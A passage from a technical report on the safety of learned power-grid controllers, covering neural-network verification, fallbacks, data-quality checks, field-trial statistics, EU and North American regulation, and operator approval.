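Random measurement noise of 0.5 percent, a common level of precision for US smart meters, raised the score of the local controllers from 0.772 to 0.773, and noise of 1 percent raised it to 0.775. The scores with full communication stayed at 0.699 to three decimals. Random noise therefore had little effect, but a constant error would shift the voltage. In the single-bus example, a meter that always reads 1 percent too high would make the voltage settle 0.7 percent too low, and the controller would remain stable there.

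### Proving what a neural network will do

Testing covers a sample of inputs. Formal verification asks a broader question: for every input in this set, does the output stay within limits? Suppose a network with one neuron decides how much generation to move to bus 2 when the load at bus 3 is *P*:

y = max(0, 1.9P − 140)

The flow on line 1–3 is then (2P − y)/3. If the neuron is off, y is zero, *P* is at most 73.7 MW, and the flow is at most 49.1 MW. If it is on, the flow is (0.1P + 140)/3, which reaches 50 MW at a load of 100 MW. This proves that the line stays within its 50 MW limit for every load from 0 to 100 MW. For loads up to 110 MW, the worst flow is 50.3 MW, so the proof fails.

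A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of neurons that are on and off. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, introduced a way to search them for power-system applications. They give each neuron a yes-or-no variable and write the network as a set of linear inequalities, so that an optimisation solver can rule out large groups of combinations at once. To check a security classifier around an operating point x₀, the solver minimises

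y_safe − y_unsafe over all x with |x − x₀| ≤ ε

where the two *y* values are the network's scores for "safe" and "unsafe". If the minimum is positive, every operating point in that range gets the answer "safe". Otherwise the solver returns a counterexample, which may be a mistake by the network or a point that really is unsafe. The team used the mistakes to retrain a classifier for a 9-bus grid, and also tested the method on grids with 14 and 162 buses.

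Such a proof can show that small meter errors, up to ε in each reading, do not change the classifier's answer. That answer may still be wrong, and the proof does not cover a dead meter or a wrong switch record.

Exact verification becomes slow on larger problems. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) reports that verification in earlier work on learned optimal power flow took up to five hours for small grids. Stiasny and colleagues found worst-case guarantees intractable for a dynamic model of a planned North Sea wind hub. Newer tools work through the neural network layer by layer to calculate upper and lower bounds on its output. This is much faster, but the bounds can be loose, so an upper bound above the limit does not prove a violation exists.

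*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) applies these tools to grids with up to 793 buses and also adds the calculated worst case to the training objective. The table gives results for neural networks that predict the voltage at every bus. A violation of 0.05 means a voltage 0.05 per unit outside its limits.

| Grid | Largest voltage violation in 5,000 tests, worst-case training | Proven ceiling, ordinary training | Proven ceiling, worst-case training |
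|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 0.08 | 2.73 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

The paper describes this as the first complete verification of all operational constraints at this scale, but that means the team calculated a ceiling for every type of violation, not that it proved violations impossible. A ceiling of 0.35 on voltage violations is of little use to an operator when the acceptable voltage range is about 0.1 wide. The true worst case may be much lower, because the team stopped each search after 100 or 300 seconds. For line flows, the ceiling was zero on the 57-bus grid, which guarantees no violations there, but it was above zero on the larger grids.

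Worst-case training of the neural network for the 793-bus grid took 28 hours instead of 20. It also made the neural network less accurate at individual buses, where it matched 85 percent of active load on average, down from 90 percent. The guarantees cover loads between 60 and 100 percent of nominal on a fixed grid layout, so they no longer apply when a line trips.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a benchmark for learned optimal power flow. The task is to show whether the worst violations of power balance, line limits and generator limits stay within a tolerance.

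Much larger systems can be certified using monotonicity. In a *monotone* system, raising any state or input never lowers a later state, so checking the highest values in a range also covers the lower ones. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 states. Line flows on a meshed grid are not generally monotone. In the triangle, more generation at bus 2 raises the flow on line 2–3 but lowers it on line 1–2. According to the paper, other systems can be embedded in larger monotone ones. The oscillator network is not a learned grid controller, however, and the method gets its information about a system only by querying a simulator, so its proofs cannot correct the simulator's errors.

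### Uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs

A controller could also act only when its predictions are reliable. Su and colleagues describe Gaussian processes, statistical models that give each prediction a range of uncertainty. If a model predicts that an action will bring a voltage to 1.03 per unit, with a standard deviation of 0.005, then two standard deviations above the prediction is 1.04, and the action is acceptable under a limit of 1.05. With a standard deviation of 0.015, the same calculation gives 1.06, and the controller would have to choose another action. These models are slow on large problems, and their ranges depend on assumptions that developers choose. If a meter has a constant bias, the model can give a narrow range around a wrong value.

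Another approach is to detect inputs that differ from the training data. A common measure is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where *x* is the new set of readings, μ the training average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the readings vary together. Suppose lines 1–2 and 2–3 each carry 30 MW on average, with a standard deviation of 5 MW, but their flows rarely differ by more than 1 or 2 MW. Readings of 35 and 25 MW are each quite normal. Their difference of 10 MW is not, and *d* shows this. The cause could be a faulty meter or a new customer at bus 2.

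This check misses errors that resemble normal data. It also needs the raw readings. If software has already replaced unusual values with training averages, as in the estimator that Moshtagh and colleagues tested, a line outage looks just like the training data. Each false alarm also hands over control needlessly.

### Handing control back and forth

Su and colleagues recommend combining safe reinforcement learning with outside verification, conservative margins or a fallback. On a grid, the fallback could be the existing automatic voltage control, a human operator, or simple local rules in each inverter. It must be ready at any moment and not depend on the component that failed. An optimisation program that takes its data from the state estimator can't serve as a fallback when the estimator is down, but an inverter can still respond to the voltage at its own terminals.

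The trigger for switching to the fallback also matters. The fallback in the Darmstadt factory relied on a measured temperature, so it could work even when the learned controller produced a wrong action with high confidence. A high number of blocked actions could be another trigger. After line outages, Malik's shield blocked the flat controller's action in about 15 percent of steps, a clear sign that the controller could not handle those conditions well.

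Software can reasonably switch to the fallback, because there may be no time to ask anyone and an unnecessary switch usually does little harm. But an operator should decide when to switch back, after someone has found the cause of the problem. Suppose a wrong record makes the learned controller overload a line, and the fallback clears the overload. Because all readings are normal again, an automatic rule would restore the learned controller, which would overload the line again. The tests by Malik, by Yuan and colleagues and by Giraud and colleagues did not include a handover, so they provide no evidence on how well operators or software would manage one.

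### When the safeguard shares the controller's mistake

A shield that uses the same data as the controller can catch a bad decision but can't detect errors in that data. In the earlier example, line 1–2 was open but recorded as closed, and the controller's 30 MW shift lowered the flow on line 1–3 from 90 MW to only 60 MW, above its 50 MW limit. A shield that simulates the shift on the same wrong model would predict a flow of 50 MW and approve the shift, and so would a second shield that used the same record.

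The table shows how different safeguards would deal with this case.

| Safeguard | Information it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power-flow shield or projection | Recorded topology and estimated state | Approves 30 MW |
| Constraints learned in training | Topology in the simulator | No protection if the controller receives the wrong topology |
| Formal verification | Grid model assumed in the proof | The proof does not apply |
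| Flow meter on line 1–3, compared with the model | Direct measurement | Shows 90 MW instead of 60 before the order |
| Comparison of expected and actual effect | Meter readings before and after the order | Shows a drop of 30 MW instead of 10 |
| Protective relay on line 1–3 | Current measured at the line | May trip the line, which protects it but cuts off bus 3 |

Safeguards help only when they have information the controller did not use. That information should arrive over a separate link, so that one attack cannot falsify the inputs of both the controller and the shield. A residual test could also expose conflicting data, but only if it does not discard the correct meter reading. Some local checks need no grid model, such as a shield described by Su and colleagues that stops a battery from charging when it is full or discharging when it is empty.

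Su and colleagues also recommend comparing expected and actual results to detect equipment that fails to execute commands. The same comparison can reveal a wrong grid model, and it works best when the controller acts in small steps. If the controller first moves only 10 MW, the wrong model predicts a drop of 3.3 MW on line 1–3, while the real drop is 10 MW. With meters that have a standard deviation of 2 MW, the difference between two readings has a typical error of 2.8 MW, so the 6.7 MW gap is large enough to justify a pause. However, small steps relieve the overload more slowly, and a sudden change in load could cause a similar gap.

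### When no available action is safe

A pause does not help if the grid is already in danger. In the earlier example with line 1–3 open, the other two lines each carry 90 MW against ratings of 80 MW, and without generation at bus 3 the only remedy is to disconnect 10 MW of customer load. If the controller is not allowed to do that, it has no safe action left, and a shield that falls back on "do nothing" leaves both lines overloaded.

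A shield must check for every outcome it is supposed to prevent. If the controller can only disconnect lines, as in Malik's appendix, a shield that checks only line loading could make things worse. Opening line 1–2 passes that check because it brings the flow on every line to zero, but it blacks out bus 3. Malik writes in the main text that the shield also rejects actions that split the grid.

Projection has no solution in this case, because no action satisfies all the limits. Engineers can let the program exceed them at a price by minimising

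‖a − ã‖² + M Σᵢ sᵢ² subject to hᵢ(s, a) ≤ sᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0

where sᵢ is the amount by which limit *i* is exceeded and *M* is a large number. The program then looks for the action with the smallest violations. With a separate weight for each limit, it can also treat some violations as worse than others. These weights decide, for example, whether a 10 MW overload is worse than disconnecting 10 MW of customers. The utility has to make that choice in advance, and it should not depend on whatever values happened to make training converge.

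How long the grid can tolerate the violation also matters. A moderately overloaded line takes minutes to heat up, which may leave time to call an operator. A voltage collapse or a cascade like the one in Spain and Portugal leaves no time for that, so only automatic equipment already in place can respond.

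## Testing, data standards and regulation before and during use

Every safeguard on a learned controller depends on conditions that people have to check, such as sound training data, a current grid model and a working fallback. Engineers check these conditions with data audits, tests and trials, and regulators have begun to require some of these checks.

### Data checks at each stage of a model's life

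The German Aerospace Center (DLR) ran a project on machine learning in grid control from January to December 2025. Its aims included data-quality standards and ways to recognise malfunctions or tampering early, according to DLR's *Artificial intelligence for the safe and secure control of critical power grids*. Gräser, Ramirez Agudelo and Karl presented the resulting data-quality framework in *Machine Learning for Power Grid Control* (2026). The framework covers a model's whole life and identifies "leverage points", where intervening can make the model more reliable.

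Tying checks to stages makes sense because a later check often cannot find an earlier mistake. If the same hour of PMU data is in both the training and the test set, for example, the accuracy score will simply be too high. For a grid controller, the checks could look like this:

| Stage | Possible check | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Compare each channel with its neighbours and with circuit laws | Swapped channels, a flat 60 Hz | Errors that match another valid grid state |
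| Labelling | Compare logged event times with the waveforms | Late or missing log entries | Events that both engineers and software misread |
| Training | Search for duplicates, and split the data by event and season | Inflated test scores | Events that never occurred while the archive was recording |
| Release | Test with deliberately damaged inputs | Dependence on a single sensor | Kinds of damage nobody tried |
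| Use | Compare live data with the training data | A new customer or a rebuilt line | A bias that was already in the training data |

ISO/IEC 5259, an international series of standards on data quality for machine learning, applies to any industry. Its parts define terms and measures, set requirements for managing data quality, and describe processes for tasks such as labelling. The measures include familiar ones, such as accuracy and completeness, and some that matter mainly for machine learning, such as the balance between classes. Counting the events in each class would have drawn attention to the shortage of harmless events in the archive that Oelhaf and colleagues used for offline reinforcement learning.

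A general standard cannot set thresholds for a particular grid and does not contain circuit laws, so a utility has to add those laws itself. Without them, the inconsistent readings of 30, 30 and 75 MW in the triangle example could pass general checks for completeness, age and normal range.

### Mapping which errors an application tolerates

Data good enough for one application may be too poor for another. *PMU Data Quality* (Miller, Silverstein and colleagues, 2017), a report for North American PMU users, proposed a way to test how much error an application can tolerate. Testers run the application many times, on a clean dataset and on copies with known errors, then draw up a "performance envelope" showing which kinds and sizes of error still leave the output accurate enough. The report cites a 2015 Oak Ridge study in which the effect of the largest permitted angle error varied by application.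 Dynamic line rating, which recalculates a line's limit as conditions change, was the most sensitive.

Suppose a program calculates the flow on line 1–3 from the voltage angles at its two ends and must detect that the true flow of 60 MW exceeds the 50 MW limit. If the true angle difference is 10 degrees, each degree corresponds to 6 MW, so the program misses the overload once the measured difference is 1.67 degrees too small. On a 60 Hz grid, a clock error of 77 microseconds is enough to cause this. If both voltage magnitude readings are also 2 percent low, the calculated flow is 57.6 MW before any clock error, and a clock error of 61 microseconds is enough to hide the overload.

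Testers therefore have to try combinations of errors, but ten kinds of error at five strengths each give 9.8 million combinations, far too many to try them all. The method also needs clean data to start with, which is hard to find in PMU archives.

An envelope of this kind would reveal weaknesses such as the boosted trees' collapse under noise in the Erlangen tests. If it covered only measurement errors, however, the German curtailment controller would have appeared robust, because noise barely affected it and the damage came from wrong line parameters in the grid model. Retraining can also change what a controller tolerates, so each new version needs a new envelope.

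Miller and colleagues suggest also using the results during operation, in a program that warns users when incoming data make an application untrustworthy. This could work for gaps and delays, which software can measure, but not for a biased instrument transformer, because the program cannot determine how large the bias is.

### Replay and hardware-in-the-loop tests

Replaying recorded faults is an inexpensive way to test a controller on real data. It can expose wrong formats, sensitivity to real noise and bad responses to known events. But the recorded grid does not react to the controller, a limitation that replay shares with offline reinforcement learning. An archive may also contain readings that arrived too late for live use. A realistic replay must withhold each reading until its original arrival time, but many archives keep only the time of measurement.

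In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a computer simulates the grid in real time and exchanges signals with physical equipment, such as a relay or a control system. The test can reveal delays, wrong units and communication faults that an ordinary simulation leaves out.

Ma, Ghamizi and colleagues (2025), in *SafePowerGraph-HIL*, tested a graph neural network with such a platform. They trained it on data from a standard power-flow program to predict the state of a 9-bus grid. They built the same grid in a real-time simulator, changed its loads every two and a half minutes, and sent the measurements through a SCADA system to a cloud database. They then fine-tuned the network on 500 cases saved this way, or about 21 hours of operation. The table gives normalised squared errors. The "slack" generator makes up any difference between supply and demand.

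| Network and test data | Bus voltages and angles | Slack generator's power |
|---|---|---|
| Original, on the power-flow program | 0.00062 | 0.00029 |
| Original, on the real-time simulator | 2.058 | 0.043 |
| Fine-tuned, on the real-time simulator | 1.789 | 0.011 |

The error for the buses rose about 3,300-fold, and fine-tuning removed only 13 percent of it. If the team normalised the error by the variance of the data, as is common, a value above 1 means the network did worse than always predicting the average. The abstract nevertheless describes the network as accurate and robust.

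Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between synthetic training data and real-world conditions. But the test used no real grid, and two simulations of the same nine buses should largely agree. A mismatch in conventions, such as a different zero point for the angles, seems a more likely cause than noise. If so, the test revealed an incompatibility between two systems, which hardware-in-the-loop tests are good at finding. It did not test control, because the network only predicted voltages and power and never acted on the grid. A hardware-in-the-loop test also cannot reveal a mistake in the simulated grid, such as the missing generation control in the 1996 database.

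Xie's review, *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, concludes that researchers still rely heavily on offline accuracy and a limited range of simulated scenarios. Xie calls for closed-loop tests, in which the controller's actions change what it measures next, and for results reported as effects on the grid, such as voltage violations or delayed protection.

Some researchers now complete a checklist on these points when they publish. Zhang, Sethuvenkatraman and colleagues (2026) answer five questions in *AutoB2G*, their paper on a simulator for buildings connected to a distribution grid. One question is whether they tested on a topology, generation mix or operating regime absent from training. They answer no because their paper is about the simulator, not how well one controller generalises.

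Another checklist question concerns effects on the larger system. In the same study, one learned controller cut the rate of voltage violations from 35.2 to 0.1 percent and electricity costs by a quarter, but the buildings' average deviation below the desired temperature rose from 0.2 to 7.3 °C. This controller would have scored well on a test that measured only voltage and cost. A checklist can expose such gaps, but it depends on honest answers and does not require anyone to fix the problem.

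### Silent running and staged authority

In silent running, also called shadow mode, a controller receives live data and records what it would do while operators run the grid as usual. This exposes the controller to real data gaps, delays and switching at no risk to customers. Engineers can look for absurd proposals and investigate cases where the controller's proposal differs from the operators' action. A difference does not show which choice was right, since only the operators' action has a measured result.

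Silent running also hides the effects of coupling. In the earlier example, two voltage controllers each corrected 120 percent of an error. In silent running, each would propose a somewhat strong but reasonable correction every time, and the growing oscillation would begin only when both acted.

Developers can then extend the controller's authority in stages. The controller might first advise operators, then carry out small actions they approve, then act alone within narrow limits, and finally use its full range of actions. Each stage limits the damage from a mistake. The Nagano system is at the advisory stage.

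A good result at one stage does not guarantee the next. Suppose a utility installs identical voltage controllers one plant at a time, and each corrects 30 percent of a shared voltage error per round. With *n* controllers, each round multiplies the error by 1 − 0.3n:

| Controllers | Factor per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | Settles almost at once |
| 5 | −0.5 | Swings that halve each round |
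| 6 | −0.8 | Swings that shrink by a fifth each round |
| 7 | −1.1 | Swings that grow |

A seventh installation could still fail after six had succeeded. An engineer who measured how quickly the voltage settled after each installation would have had a warning, but might have missed it by checking only that the voltage stayed within limits.

### What a trial without failures can prove

If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below λ, this probability must be no more than 5 percent, which requires

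T ≥ ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure per 10,000 hours therefore takes about 30,000 hours without a failure, or 3.4 years. If one failure occurs, the required total rises to about 47,000 hours, or 5.4 years.

This target is modest, since one failure per 10,000 hours is almost one a year. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has four safety levels. Even the lowest requires a continuously operating system to have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, which a trial would need 34 years to show.

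Ten copies of the model running at once would accumulate 3.4 years of operation in about four months, but these hours would not be independent because the copies would probably fail in the same heatwave. Four months may also not include a heatwave.

The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. The Nagano models began advising operators on 16 May 2023, so if they have run without a break, they passed 30,000 hours in October 2026. Even a perfect record would support the claim only if neither the models nor the grid had changed much. The record would also reflect the operators' decisions as well as the models' advice, because the operators could reject bad advice.

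In principle, evidence of a model's reliability must be collected again each time it is retrained. The East China voltage-control paper recommends retraining every day, and a day without failures supports only a claim of fewer than one failure per eight hours. Engineers can carry over some confidence from earlier versions by making every new version pass the same set of difficult test cases, but passing doesn't show how it will handle other cases.

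Field trials also include few hours of rare conditions. If a controller can fail only in the 20 most stressful hours of a year, a trial of 3.4 years includes 68 such hours. If it never fails in them, the trial shows only that it fails in fewer than about one in 23 such hours. Field trials therefore reveal frequent problems well, but evidence about extreme conditions has to come mostly from simulation.

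### Monitoring after release

Engineers can keep comparing predicted and measured effects for as long as a controller is in use. If meter readings have a typical error of 2 MW, a single before-and-after comparison has a typical error of 2.8 MW, which is too large to detect that the controller's predictions are off by 1 MW. Averaging over about 70 actions reduces the typical error to a third of a megawatt, which is small enough. At one action a day, that takes ten weeks.

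This kind of monitoring can reveal an outdated line parameter or a plant that no longer responds fully to commands. It would miss a constant bias in a meter, because the bias cancels out when one reading is subtracted from the other. It also cannot show how the controller would behave in conditions that have not occurred since its release.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, imposes most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's page *Critical Infrastructure*, AI is high-risk if its developers intend it as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply, because a failure could endanger lives and disrupt society and the economy.

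McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that a system falls into this category only if it meets all the conditions in the Commission's draft guidelines. The guidelines are not legally binding, but ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* calls them the main interpretative reference available. An amendment in July 2026 added that AI that only assists users or optimises performance is not automatically a safety component if its failure creates no health or safety risk.

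A learned relay that disconnects short circuits would probably qualify as a safety component, because it directly protects people and equipment. A program that only reduces transmission losses by 1 percent probably would not, if its errors could not cause dangerous voltages. Congestion control is harder to classify, because an operator might describe it as a way to save money on redispatch, but a wrong order can overload a line. The Act's preamble adds to the uncertainty by describing safety components as systems that infrastructure can function without, whereas a grid cannot run for long without some form of congestion control.

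The same amendment postponed the main high-risk duties, which were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses that the Act lists directly, including critical infrastructure. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for these uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws. The 2027 date therefore applies to a learned controller that serves as a safety component in the electricity supply. Systems already in service when the duties begin generally come under them only after a significant design change.

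Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups or fail-safe plans. Developers must also address data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes, and limit harmful feedback loops in systems that keep learning. Other articles cover training data quality, automatic logs and human oversight.

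A developer who had never tested a controller with faulty inputs would fail to meet these duties, but "appropriate" sets no numerical threshold. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, and a developer who follows an officially recognised one is presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. Robustness metrics such as those in the INESC TEC study could eventually help, but the Act does not require any particular set. Developers of infrastructure systems can also assess their own compliance, without an outside body.

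### Robustness standards and reinforcement learning

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. The standard is voluntary and suits questions such as whether a classifier's answer stays the same when every reading changes by up to 1 percent. The actions of a controller trained by reinforcement learning change the readings it receives next, so a proof about its output at one step does not prove that the grid stays safe over a hundred steps.

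A proof might correctly show, for example, that changing the voltage reading by 0.01 per unit never changes the intended correction by more than 0.012 in the voltage controller that corrects 120 percent of an error. The voltage settles when measurements are fresh, but if they arrive one round late, its swings grow by about 10 percent a round, even though the controller and the proof are unchanged. To cover this case, engineers must analyse the controller, the grid and the delay together, as Yuan and colleagues did for a controller and a simplified grid.

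Xie finds a similar gap in other general frameworks, including the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST. These frameworks help organise the work but do not fully address decisions that may need checking within milliseconds or errors that spread through a physical network.

### North American rules and guidance

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory for owners and operators of the large transmission grids in the United States and much of Canada. They apply to control-centre software whether or not it uses machine learning. Transmission operators must assess the state of their grid at least every 30 minutes and have procedures for dealing with poor real-time data. The security standards also require companies to record and control changes to important systems, using a baseline that covers items such as operating systems, application software and security patches.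 It is less clear whether changing a model's learned values, but not its program code, counts as a change. Most local distribution grids, where researchers often test learned voltage control, are outside NERC's rules.

NERC has also published a white paper on machine learning in real-time operations, but it is guidance and creates no new duties. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and Australian, British, Canadian, German and other partners issued principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The principles, which also create no new duties, advise companies to understand the risks specific to AI, consider whether a task needs AI, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms.

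Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) offers utilities a voluntary framework for judging whether they are ready to use AI, starting from the consequences of failure. It cites data from many industries in which 95 percent of organisations reported little or no measurable return on their AI investments. That figure measures business value, so it is little evidence of how often such systems are unsafe.

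| Document | Is it binding? | What it means for a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Robustness, logs and human oversight, if the controller is a safety component |
| European Commission's classification guidelines | No | Help in deciding whether it is one |
| NERC reliability standards | Yes, on large transmission grids | General duties on data, security and software changes |
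| NERC white paper and the CISA principles | No | Advice on risks, testing and oversight |
| ISO/IEC 5259 and 24029-2 | Only if a law or contract makes them so | Methods for checking data and neural networks |
| New York order of September 2026 | Yes, for utilities under the order | Disclosure of AI uses and policies |

Some utilities want clearer rules. *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*, from Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative, reports on a meeting of American and European utility organisations. Participants said that adoption of AI would depend on trusted data, validation and regulatory confidence, among other things.

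### New York's inventory and the missing records

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, they must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. The commission's concerns include misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and state which kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI.

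The order opens an inquiry and contains no findings about whether the systems work, although news coverage has called it an audit. An inventory can reveal a model that the regulator, or even the utility's own management, did not know about, but not that the model has learned from mislabelled data. The coverage mentions uses including outage prediction, equipment inspection, customer service and finding capacity for large new customers, but no learned controller that acts on the grid.

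To investigate a mistake, engineers also need records of individual decisions. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, cites an expert who believes that few utilities could work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement and not a survey result.

NERC's rules on network security require documentation. An article in Utility Dive gives the illustrative example of a monitoring system that flags 10,000 events a day and an AI tool that passes on only 500 of them. The article argues that most utilities could not explain to an auditor why the tool dismissed the other 9,500. A learned filter for grid alarms would raise the same problem.

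A slow controller needs little storage to keep a good record. If it receives 5,000 values every five minutes and each takes 8 bytes, a year of inputs takes about 4.2 gigabytes. The log should also include the model version, the recorded topology, any readings that software replaced, the proposed action, the response of the shield or operator, and the measured result. For fast protection, storing 48 channels at 6,400 samples a second, with 8 bytes per sample, would take about 77 terabytes a year, so a relay can realistically save only the data around each event.

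Such a log lets engineers run the same model on the same inputs and confirm what it did. Finding out why it did so is harder, but they can change one reading at a time and see whether the decision changes. If the log holds only the cleaned data, they may never discover that software replaced a correct reading with an average.

### Operator approval as a safeguard

Many proposals rely on an operator to approve each action. An operator may have information the software lacks, such as that a crew is working on a line or that a plant has been slow to respond to instructions. The operator can also ask for a second calculation or call a neighbouring control centre.

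An operator's approval is a weaker check when the operator has the same information as the controller. In the earlier example, line 1–2 was open but recorded as closed, and the controller proposed to move 30 MW. If the screen shows only the calculated flow falling from 60 to 50 MW, even a careful operator will approve the move. The operator could catch the error if the screen also showed the meter reading of 90 MW. Operators can also make the same mistake as the software, as a MISO operator did with the Stuart–Atlanta line in 2003.

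Reliable software also makes checking feel unnecessary. A controller that gives advice every five minutes makes 288 recommendations a day. If one in a thousand is wrong, a bad one appears about every three and a half days. An operator who approved them all without looking would be right 99.9 percent of the time, while checking each for a minute would take almost five hours a day. The EU AI Act calls the tendency to rely on software without checking it "automation bias" and requires developers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of it, but awareness alone does not give operators time to check.

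Xie warns that operators who rely too much on opaque advice may lose track of what is happening on the grid, while those who distrust it may ignore useful help. The review also finds that researchers often discuss human oversight in general terms but rarely specify requirements for intervention, alarms, returning to an earlier version or investigating incidents.

Utilities could test whether operators check recommendations by planting bad ones in simulator training exercises, since a high approval rate does not show this. If operators caught all 20 planted errors, the utility could be 95 percent confident that they catch at least 86 percent of similar errors under similar conditions. The exercises should include busy periods, because a storm produces more alarms and recommendations and leaves operators the least time for each.

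The system also needs a rule for what happens when the operator does not respond. Treating silence as approval would give the controller full authority whenever the control room is busy, without anyone having decided to grant it. However, an overload may continue if the controller has to wait for an operator who is dealing with something else. The better choice depends on the action, because a small shift of generation is much easier to reverse than disconnecting customers.

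An operator has time to review a recommendation for a moderate overload, which takes minutes to become dangerous. But the cascade in Spain and Portugal took about 90 seconds, and a relay has to act within a fraction of a second. In those cases, people can control the software only beforehand, by deciding which actions it may take on its own and testing them under the conditions in which it would take them.
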